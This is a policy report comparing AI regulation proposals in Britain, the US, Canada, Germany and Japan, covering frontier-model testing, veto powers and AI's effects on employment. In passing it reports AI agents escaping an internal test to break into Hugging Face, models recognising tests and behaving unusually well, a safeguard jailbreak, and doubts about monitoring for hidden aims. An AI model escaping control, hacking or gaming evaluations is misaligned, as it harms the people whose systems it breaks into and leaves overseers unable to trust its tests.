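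Byrne's committee does not believe any one law would be enough, and recommends a strategy that could combine five approaches: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention on AI safety. It also wants the state to keep enough skilled people to understand frontier models, and regulation to be flexible enough to change as the models do. The duty to prevent harm resembles the duty of care in Marsha Blackburn's draft bill and would be just as hard to define, but it would cover dangers nobody had foreseen.

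The committee's report may not represent the parties' positions. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and none from Reform or the Greens, and backbenchers who agree to a report do not commit their leaders to it. Still, a committee with two Conservative members called for a legal duty on developers four months after Badenoch's warning about overregulation, and it argued for the duty by presenting safety as a condition of growth. A party that wants Conservative votes for a safety bill would do well to use the same argument.

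A second committee reached a similar conclusion, starting from different concerns. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) is about discrimination, privacy and the difficulty of getting a remedy when an AI system has harmed someone. Woollacott (2026), in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, reports that the committee wants a new oversight body "with teeth" to cover the entire AI supply chain. The committee, chaired by Alex Sobel, has twelve members from the same three parties, with one independent peer. Politicians from these parties seem able to agree that existing law is inadequate, whether they are concerned about catastrophes or everyday unfairness.

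The three parties have agreed on less than American candidates are promising. None of the ten gaps concerns jobs or electricity bills, and none is devoted to children. It is probably easier for three parties to agree that a company should report accidents than to agree on who should pay for retraining.

Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, which in this case means January 2027. Burnham's exchange with Byrne was an informal first reply. Byrne said the four principles echoed many of the committee's own, then asked whether the companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had been talking to the companies directly and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene. He did not promise the legal powers the committee had asked for, so the exchange gave the government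 no new way to act if a company refused to show a model to the AI Security Institute.

### Platforms in Canada, Germany and Japan

Mark Carney's Liberals fought Canada's election of April 2025 mainly over how to respond to Donald Trump's tariffs, and they treated AI as a way to make the economy stronger and more independent. Their platform offered small and medium-sized companies a tax credit worth 20% of the cost of adopting AI, provided they could show that they were adding jobs. The credit works in the opposite way to Duncan-Jordan's levy, though a growing company might have hired the same people anyway. The Liberals also promised more data centres, more clean power, help with retraining, and new laws against sexual deepfakes and the online exploitation of children. The platform did not promise compulsory tests for frontier models or revive an earlier Liberal bill to regulate high-impact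 AI systems, which had lapsed in January 2025 when Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament.

Germany's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian sister party, the CSU, won the election of February 2025 with a joint programme that supported AI and was wary of regulation. They called for a federal digital ministry and for the European Union's AI law to be applied with as little bureaucracy as possible. They promised to cut electricity prices by at least five cents per kilowatt-hour for everyone, which would also help data centres. Their best-known digital proposal for protecting children was to make internet providers keep records of users' IP addresses so that the police could trace people who share images of abuse. The programme proposed nothing like an AI dividend or a tax on automation.

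Team Mirai, a small Japanese party, is the most unusual of the three because it wants to use AI to change politics itself. The engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded it in 2025, won a seat in the upper house that July, and led it to 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026. The party published its draft manifesto online and used AI to collect suggestions from the public and discuss them. Its main promises in 2026 were lower social insurance contributions, a tax cut for parents that grows with the number of children, and investment in fields such as robots and self-driving vehicles. They did not cover frontier model testing or data centres' power use.

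| | Testing | Work | Children | Energy | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnham government | Four international guardrails; more money for testing | Promise that workers will not bear the cost | Social media ban for under-16s | Faster grid connections in AI growth zones, begun under Keir Starmer | A British law on frontier models |
| Canada's Liberals | No compulsory tests | Tax credit tied to new jobs; retraining | Laws on deepfakes and online exploitation | More clean power and data centres | Catastrophic risk |
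| Germany's CDU/CSU | Light application of EU law | No separate plan for AI job losses | Data retention to trace abusers | Lower electricity prices | A way to share AI's gains |
| Japan's Team Mirai | Not a main promise | Lower social insurance contributions | Tax cut for parents | Not a main promise | Catastrophic risk |

### Why the contents differ

Timing probably explains much of the difference. All three foreign platforms came out before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Carney and the German parties would very likely write something different today, just as Burnham sounds different from Labour's 2024 manifesto. It is therefore risky to conclude from these documents that Canadians care less about safety than the British do.

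Whether a country hosts frontier developers affects what its politicians can credibly offer. Bernie Sanders can propose taking half of OpenAI's shares, but Carney cannot. Cohere, a respected Canadian developer of language models, is much smaller than the leading American companies. Britain is in between, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most of the advanced models come from companies based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction. It is natural for politicians in such a country to emphasise diplomacy, data centres and the use of models developed abroad.

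They may also fear deterring investors. A peer in a Lords debate of June 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), said that America fears falling behind China, whereas Britain "fears impeding growth" and points to Europe as a warning. But Europe is the best evidence that a government can regulate developers it does not host. The European Union produces few frontier models, yet it has the strictest law on them. It can regulate American companies because they want to sell to its 450 million people. Britain, with a market less than a sixth of that size, would find it harder to impose very different demands.

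Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. A German party, like any other in the EU, cannot offer these rules to voters as something new or repeal them alone, so it campaigns on how strictly officials should apply them. The Act gives Germans more legal protection from frontier models than the British have, even though the CDU and CSU wrote less about the danger in their programme than Burnham has said about it.

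The effect of coalition government is less certain. The CDU and CSU expected to need a partner and had to negotiate a new programme with the Social Democrats after the election, so they had little reason to draft an AI policy as detailed as Warner's six bills. Coalitions are rare in Canada, but governments often lack a majority and need other parties' votes. A party that expects to govern alone has more reason to work out the details beforehand. Labour expected to do so in 2024 and still wrote only a sentence or so about frontier developers, which suggests that the constitution matters less than how urgent the subject seems.

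Small parties can specialise, as Team Mirai does, because nobody expects them to run the whole government. In a closely divided parliament, they can trade their votes for action on one or two of their promises. Team Mirai has little to bargain with now, since Japan's governing Liberal Democrats won more than two thirds of the lower house seats in the same election.

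## Safety testing: who tests, when, and who can stop a release

Andy Burnham, Alex Bores, Mark Warner and the six companies that signed the White House Accord all want somebody to check frontier models, but they want different checks. "Mandatory safety testing" could mean that a company describes its own tests on its website, or that an agency can keep a model off the market. A party writing a plank on testing has to decide which models to cover, who tests them and when, how much the public sees, and what happens to a model that fails.

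### The choices inside a testing plank

Most legislators use computing power and company size to decide which AI models to regulate, because nobody knows which models are dangerous until someone has tested them. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July after revising their June draft, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It adds duties for "large" developers, which have revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years, and further duties for "very large" developers, for which those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion.

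Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposed a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A developer would also need more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly research spending. A laboratory that spends billions of investors' money on research but has nothing yet to sell would therefore fall under Anthropic's rules, but it would not count as large under the FRONTIER Act, which requires both revenue and spending.

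Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on what models can do may eventually make more sense, because training keeps getting more efficient. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law if it was trained cheaply.

The developer knows its model best and has the most to gain if it passes. A private evaluator is more detached, unless it depends on the developer for its income. A government can use classified knowledge of hacking and weapons, but it answers to politicians. What the tester examines also matters. An auditor who checks that a company followed its own safety policy may never assess whether the policy was any good, and can do both without testing the model.

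Most proposals schedule tests around a model's release. But the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so a rule that required testing only shortly before release might have applied too late. It is also hard to decide how much to publish about a test, because outsiders can't judge a test they know nothing about, but a full account of how a model broke into a network would help people who want to do the same.

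### Voluntary access, and the June export controls

The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is the lightest of the five main designs. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out any compulsory licence. The White House had said that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

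This design needed no vote in Congress, and the NSA probably knows more about hacking than any private auditor. But it deals only with hacking, and a developer can't look up a classified threshold to see whether its next model will cross it.

Ten days later the government stopped a release anyway. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, in the United States or abroad, could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

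The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a narrow "jailbreak", a way to get round the model's safeguards by asking Fable to read some software and fix the flaws. The company found that other public models could do the same. It also said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have known something they did not share. But Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026), so the concern was resolved in less than three weeks.

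OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company objected to such arrangements becoming the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). It got approval for a broad launch in July (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covered (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

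### Disclosure laws and audits

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish and follow a safety policy, describe their risk assessments when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state. California allows 15 days for most incident reports and New York allows 72 hours. Developers do not need either state's approval to release a model.

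Under these laws, a company that promises not to release a model above a certain level of danger and then releases it has broken the law. But the company writes the promise, so it has a reason to keep it vague. The New York legislature's original bill would have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the strictest bills failed, while modest ones that resemble what the industry already does became law.

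Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring a yearly independent third-party audit. The bill, which passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5 according to MeriTalk, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as otherwise very similar to the laws in California and New York. Dougherty (2026) reports that legislators estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, which gives developers a good reason to follow the rules everywhere.

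The audit only confirms whether companies comply "with their own standards", as NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out, so a developer with a weak policy could pass every year. Audits are also not required until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Even so, employees will know that someone outside the company will read its internal records, which may discourage them from ignoring inconvenient rules. California is moving in the same direction, and Trahan expects it to begin certifying independent evaluators soon.

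### Compulsory government tests

Senator Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require the NSA to test every frontier model before release. His office says some models can now find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves, faster than people can. It says only a few known models are thought to have this ability so far. The bill would also create a public register of frontier models and a committee to recommend how to measure their risks.

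Warner's summary does not set a pass mark or specify what would happen to a model that the NSA considered dangerous. The full bill could do both, but a party that copied the summary into its platform would be promising a test with no stated consequences.

Choosing the NSA creates another difficulty, because the agency breaks into foreign systems as well as protecting American ones, and an unreleased model that is very good at hacking would be useful to it. Warner seems aware of this tension, since the bill orders a review of how the government decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. The NSA is also less obviously suited to judging whether a model could help someone make a biological virus. A civilian centre could lead the tests and call on the NSA for those that involve hacking.

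### Powers to pause or certify

The FRONTIER Act divides the work between private verifiers and the government. Each very large developer would hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. Unlike an Illinois auditor, the verifier would judge, at least every six months, whether the company's safety policy and safeguards are good enough, and would examine models the company uses only internally. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill because it licenses people to make these judgements instead of writing into law technical standards, which would soon be out of date.

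Under this strange standard, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that might cure diseases could therefore pass despite carrying quite a large risk, and nobody can measure either the benefits or the risk well.

The FRONTIER Act would allow an emergency order to stop a model's release, development or internal use if the Secretary of Commerce found an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison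 for up to ten years.

In December Trahan described an updated version under which evaluators would work inside the largest laboratories and developers would have to report near misses. The government could order specific fixes, or pause a model, when a developer "fails to adequately mitigate catastrophic risk". This appears to drop the requirement that the danger be imminent, which would make the power much easier to use. The July bill has sponsors from both parties, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists it as pending in committee.

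Ro Khanna's proposed certification would bar a company from releasing a model until an agency approved it, whereas the FRONTIER Act lets a company release its model unless the government steps in. Certification is safer if the agency is competent, because a model would stay unreleased while the agency was delayed or uncertain. It is more expensive if the agency is slow. Khanna has not explained what standard a model would have to meet.

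Anthropic's framework would have an independent evaluator review the company's risk reports and publish any disagreement. Under its options for government power, an agency could fine a developer, prohibit it from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, and contrasts it with an OpenAI proposal in which the evaluator cannot block a release. The comparison with aircraft makes Anthropic's plan sound slightly stricter than it is, because an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, while Anthropic's remedies mostly affect the developer's next model.

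### When a model passes its developer's tests and fails an outside one

Suppose a very large American developer finishes a model that passes all the company's own tests. Two weeks before the planned release, an outside evaluator bypasses the safeguards, and the model breaks into a replica of a hospital's computer network.

| Design | What happens next | Who could stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order | If the developer has volunteered the model, it may agree with officials to release it to a few partners first. The public may hear nothing. | Nobody under the order itself; Commerce could try export controls again |
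| California and New York | The developer decides what to fix. On release it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and the part outsiders played. | The developer; the state could penalise it later for breaking its own policy |
| Illinois | The same, and from 2028 an auditor checks whether the company followed its policy. | The developer |
| Warner's bill | The NSA runs its own test before release. | Not specified |
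| FRONTIER Act, July text | A licensed verifier reports the problem, and the developer has a week to answer. If the danger is catastrophic and imminent, the verifier tells Commerce within 72 hours. | The Secretary of Commerce |
| FRONTIER Act, updated | An evaluator inside the company may find the problem earlier. The government can order a particular fix. | The government, if the developer's fix is inadequate |
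| Khanna's proposal | The developer fixes the model and tries again for a certificate. | The certifying agency, by doing nothing |
| Anthropic's framework | The evaluator publishes its disagreement with the company, and an agency looks for a violation. | An agency or a court, though mainly after release |

Under the state laws, the only mandatory rules for frontier developers in the United States today, the developer could patch the model over a weekend and release it on schedule. That could be the right decision, because the patch might work and the replica might have been easier to enter than a real hospital. But the people deciding would lose money from a delay. The outside test might also never have happened, since neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to commission one.

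The July version of the FRONTIER Act might not stop this model either. A break-in at one hospital would not obviously injure more than 50 people or cost $1 billion, and lawyers could argue about whether the risk was imminent. The updated version better suits a danger that is serious but not immediate. A platform that promises a power to halt releases should therefore specify how serious the danger must be before anyone can use that power. British ministers would face the same question if they created one, since Liam Byrne's committee identified the lack of any such power as one of the gaps it found.

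### What a test can and cannot show

If a model breaks into a network during a test, the tester knows it can do so. The tester learns much less from a failed attempt, because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt, more time or a few additional tools.

In the AI Security Institute's results of December 2026, two recent OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never managed it. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were fighting back, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models some extra access, so the results don't show how often a criminal using the public version would succeed against a well-defended company. Still, the improvement between models shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated, and a yearly audit could easily miss a change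 of that size.

It is harder to test whether a model has developed aims of its own. In October 2026 the independent evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's report on this danger and agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July. METR's main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than the company's safeguards or training, so this reassurance weakens as the models improve. METR also called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling the problem out, and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

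METR's review also supports giving evaluators access to private material. METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A disclosure law guarantees access only to the published report, and a reader who had only that would have been too optimistic. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework would give evaluators the unredacted documents.

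AI testing is an imperfect match for the approval of medicines, though politicians often compare the two. Just Security explains that a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, whereas a model behaves differently after further training, in the hands of a malicious user, or when someone connects it to other systems. Developers have also found that models sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave unusually well. When Fable was released, no tester had found a universal way round its safeguards, but Anthropic expects that somebody eventually will.

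Testing is still worthwhile, because a test that catches some dangerous models is better than no test, and the hacking results are informative. But a party should be careful about promising that certified models will be "safe", because no agency can currently know that. It could more honestly promise that the government will check for certain dangers, keep checking for them once a model is released, and act on what it finds.

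### Are there enough testers?

Researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology think most of what an evaluation regime needs does not exist yet, including the evaluators and the definitions of unacceptable risk. Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists, but it still proposes requiring developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law's passage. If demand for evaluators rises faster than the supply of experts, companies may hire people who know how to audit paperwork but have never tried to make a model misbehave.

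Very few companies could meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a very large developer, so the country needs a few excellent teams rather than thousands of inspectors. The bill would let a verifier subcontract specialist work, such as biology, and would have Congress's auditors report every year on whether the market is working. A party should close one loophole in the bill. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licenses the first one with room for a client, so if Commerce never licensed any, the duty would never begin.

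A shortage of evaluators also makes it easier for companies to choose a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that the industry could pay into a common fund. Random assignment would probably do more for independence than conflict-of-interest forms, because evaluators would not need to please developers to get work. The FRONTIER Act lets each developer choose its own verifier, but a verifier could lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards.

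### Small firms and open models

The cost to small firms is a weak objection to these proposals, since a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would normally have no obligations under them. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, supporters argue that linking the rules to research spending spares smaller innovators from red tape. But the bill adds the computing used for later changes to the computing used for the original model, so a small company that adapts a very large open model may need a lawyer to work out whether it has become a frontier developer.

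Open-weight models are a much harder problem because anyone who downloads the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can remove the safeguards, and an emergency order could not recover the copies. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for these models. Anthropic's remedies are least useful for them because they mostly come after release. The FRONTIER Act sensibly treats publishing weights as a significant change that can call for a new risk assessment.

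American courts may limit how Congress can regulate open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent rulings have left the federal government little room to do so. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. If a judge did treat weights as speech, a rule requiring permission before publication would be the hardest kind to defend. Khanna's certificate would therefore be more vulnerable to this challenge than a duty to test and report.

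A foreign developer could also publish weights without asking any American agency, so even a perfect American test would not cover every model that Americans might face. The best response is to prepare for attacks as well as try to prevent them. The second half of Anthropic's framework aims to make biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the technology comes from. A testing plank needs similar measures alongside it.

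### Who would control the veto?

A government that can block a model can ask for something in return for approving it. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that an administration could start with reasonable safety conditions and go on to restrict what models may say. The left-leaning Center for American Progress has a similar fear about the present arrangement. It imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" with early access to a new model before an election, while refusing the Democrats the same access.

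These worries are more than theoretical, because Anthropic had been fighting the administration for months over the military's use of its models when Commerce acted. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials wanted to hurt a company they disliked and calls the result "an arbitrary, post-hoc system". Its evidence for the motive is circumstantial, but because the process was secret, the government could not easily disprove the suspicion.

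In June, the administration took a model off the market ten days after the executive order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. This counts against the conclusion some people draw that the government should have no veto, because a president who believes that a model threatens national security will find some power to use. Congress can decide whether the president must present evidence, meet deadlines and face review by a judge when using that power.

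Anthropic would let an agency act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk, and one of its options would make the agency go to court first. The FRONTIER Act relies on the hearing, on notice to Congress within three days of an order, and on a clause that makes its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. If that clause had been law in June, Commerce could not have used export controls on those grounds, though it might have given a different reason.

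The bill's protections are weakest at the beginning, because courts could review the first order only on constitutional grounds. A hostile Secretary of Commerce could keep a model off the market for up to 45 days before an ordinary legal challenge, which is a long time in an industry where rivals release new models every few weeks. But a judge who suspended the order immediately might let a dangerous model spread before anyone had examined the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to hold a court hearing within a week or so and withhold the model until then. If Democrats put a veto in their platform and it became law before January 2029, Trump's appointees would be the first to use it.

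## Employment: reporting job losses, retraining workers and sharing the gains

A safe AI model can still put a translator out of work, and a power to stop dangerous releases would not help. To deal with such job losses, politicians have proposed training, layoff reports, public jobs, new taxes and yearly cheques. Which proposals make sense depends mostly on how many jobs AI eliminates. If it creates about as many as it destroys, workers mainly need help changing jobs. If the losses are concentrated in particular occupations or age groups, the government has to identify the affected workers and support them for a few years. The country would need a new way to give most people an income only if paid work became permanently scarce.

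Estimates of AI's effect on jobs vary widely. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. That October, the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, who work for Bernie Sanders, warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* that AI and automation could destroy nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. They got that number by asking ChatGPT to estimate it, so it deserves little weight. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, concludes in *AI and the Labor Market* that any net effect on employment so far is probably positive.

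### What AI has done to employment so far

The study that politicians and economists argue about most is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), from Stanford. It used records from ADP, which runs the payroll for about one in six American workers, to track employment by age in occupations more and less exposed to AI, up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

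The 19% gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer of these young people, not because they dismissed them, and basic pay changed little. Jobs declined where people mainly use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or grew where they use it to help with their own work. In the November 2025 version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put the gap at 16% after allowing for shocks that hit a whole company, so one firm's bad year could not explain it.

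The economists themselves give several good reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They call their results descriptive, not proof of cause. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), adds that the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and that two papers find hiring in exposed occupations was already falling between those two dates. With extra controls for such influences, the decline among young workers becomes notable only in 2024. That later date makes AI a more believable cause, because the models of 2022 could not have replaced many people.

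Other studies find very little effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They compared graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when a new class was looking for work, with the same group in those months of earlier years, with older graduates and with young people without a degree. Unemployment among the new graduates did not rise significantly on any of these comparisons. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had not started looking, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate.

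SIEPR found that unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points after 2022 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. In a large Danish study, AI changed how people spent their time at work but not their employment, hours or earnings. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) also found no sign that exposure to AI was related to changes in employment.

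These results conflict less than they seem to. A graduate who can't get a programming job and goes to work in a shop counts as employed in a household survey, but does not appear among the programmers in ADP's records. Household surveys also cover far fewer young programmers than ADP's records do, so they could easily miss a moderate effect. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, 2026) found that firms that adopted AI slowed their hiring of juniors, which fits the Stanford pattern.

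The best guess for now is that job losses are concentrated in entry-level roles in a few white-collar careers, and that AI is one of several causes. A candidate who says mass unemployment has begun is wrong on this evidence. But the data end in summer 2026, and firms take time to reorganise around new technology, so a party writing a platform for 2028 can't rule out much larger losses by the time it takes office.

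### Training and apprenticeships

The White House would add AI training to existing programmes and study how tasks change, which is reasonable if most people keep their jobs. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona starts from a similar hope but wants to spend much more. His September 2025 plan, *AI for America*, would create an AI Horizon Fund that the leading AI companies would pay for. Congress would not have to approve the fund's spending every year. The money would go to union apprenticeships, community college courses, AI training at public job centres, energy infrastructure and more generous unemployment insurance.

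Kelly has not chosen which charge would finance the fund. He suggests basing it on companies' use of power, water and land, on profits from AI-driven advertising tools, or on windfall gains, which would affect quite different companies. When he published the plan, he said he had no immediate intention of introducing a bill, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' emerging AI playbook*. He also worried about 10 million people losing their jobs to AI without a good alternative, and a training course might not be enough for them.

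The record of retraining is mixed. Kelly concedes that Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition, "too often failed workers" and was short of money. Evaluators at Mathematica, a research firm, found in 2012 that the programme's participants earned less than similar workers who had not taken part. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared applicants whose cases happened to go to stricter or more lenient officials. Those admitted to the programme earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years, although the yearly gain eventually faded. Programmes that train people for a particular local industry, with employers involved from the start, have done better in randomised trials.

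AI makes it harder to choose what to teach, because a two-year course in bookkeeping software could be out of date before the student finishes. It may also make teaching easier. In a call centre study described by SIEPR, an AI assistant helped novices resolve about 30% more problems an hour but did not help the most skilled workers. Apprenticeships suit the problem in the Stanford data better than classroom courses do, because an apprenticeship is a first job.

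### Can a company say which layoffs AI caused?

Mark Warner and the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley want better information first. Their bill, announced in *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025), would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results. According to CIO Dive, the draft counted people laid off "largely due to AI" and gave companies 30 days after each quarter to report.

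Several states ask employers about AI's role in layoffs through their versions of the WARN Act, the law that requires notice of mass layoffs. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, lists New York, Connecticut and California, where the new requirement starts in July 2027. California's amendment does not change the size of layoff covered, the 60 days' notice or the penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*.

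In March 2025, New York added a checkbox to its layoff notice form asking whether "technological innovation or automation" had contributed to the layoffs, with discouraging results. About a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked it, according to the National Law Review. Yet Challenger, Gray and Christmas, which counts job cuts announced nationwide, found that employers had blamed AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total.

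Probably neither number is right. Companies have a reason to overstate AI's role in press releases, where it can make a struggling business look modern, and to understate it on government forms, where it invites questions and perhaps eventually a tax. The cause can also be unclear. Suppose a software company hired too many people during the pandemic, dismisses 500 of them to pay for computing power, and gives the rest an AI assistant. Its managers might honestly disagree about whether AI caused the layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs the consultancy Guardian HR, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

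Layoff notices also miss small cuts. New York's rules generally cover employers with at least 50 full-time staff who lay off 25 or more, if those laid off make up a third of the people at the site, according to SHRM, the association of human resources managers. A more serious gap is that notices can't record jobs that companies never advertised, where the Stanford economists found most of the damage. Representative Sara Jacobs, who sponsors the House version of the Warner–Hawley bill, says its reports would also cover changes in hiring, which would make them more useful than the state forms.

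Adding questions to existing federal surveys would probably work better still. Sen. Mark Warner and other senators asked for this in a letter in March (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). Employers would report the occupations and pay of the people they hire and lose, and how many hires, vacancies and layoffs are directly related to AI. A company has less reason to distort its answers when nobody will publish them under its name. A party could promise both, but it shouldn't make anyone's benefits depend on whether a former employer admits that AI caused the job loss.

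### Warner's transition fund

Senator Warner's temporary fund for workers avoids that mistake because it could help workers in any job that technology is disrupting. His office says the fund's board would pay for individual training accounts, tuition in fields with vacancies, training run with particular industries, and better labour market data. It could also give employers grants to keep workers or move them to new roles.

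The grants to employers are the riskiest part. Keeping someone in work is usually cheaper and kinder than retraining them after a year of unemployment, but a company would also take the money for people it never meant to dismiss. The board could limit this by paying only for workers who change roles. Five years of funding would suit a short disruption, but if entry-level jobs keep disappearing, the fund would close just as more people needed it.

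### Public jobs, and the taxes to pay for them

Ro Khanna's "Work for America" would have the federal government hire a million people for public works and technical training. Fortune (2026) compares it to the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed millions in the 1930s. In a February speech that he adapted for Fox News, Khanna said the work would include childcare, care for the elderly and rebuilding towns, and promised 1,000 new trade schools and technical institutes. A wealth tax and a token tax would pay for the programme. Tokens are the small chunks of text in which AI companies measure and charge for the use of their models.

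Greg Casar's version, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026), concentrates on the tax. Casar thinks retraining alone, at a time of mass unemployment, would be "like offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". He proposes to charge AI providers by both tokens and computing power, so that a company could not avoid the tax by counting tokens differently. Use by big corporations would be taxed at a higher rate. The government would adjust the rate so that the revenue created jobs as fast as AI eliminated them.

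A public job gives someone a wage, a routine and something to put on a CV, which matters a lot to a 23-year-old who can't start a career. The government also has plenty of useful work to offer. But a redundant insurance analyst may be a poor carer, and the programme might compete with private employers for the people they most need. Timing is also a problem because, as Fortune pointed out, youth unemployment had fallen from a peak of 9.2% the year before to 7.6% when Khanna promoted his plan in May 2026. A programme that expands automatically when unemployment rises would be easier to defend than one that creates a million jobs at once.

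In *Why We Need to Tax AI*, Massachusetts senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) proposes taxing the electricity that AI data centres use. She also asks for a wealth tax, higher taxes on capital gains and a stronger minimum tax on very profitable corporations. The money would go towards universal health care, free education and apprenticeships, a jobs guarantee and better unemployment insurance. Universal health care would cover the many Americans who lose their insurance when they lose their jobs.

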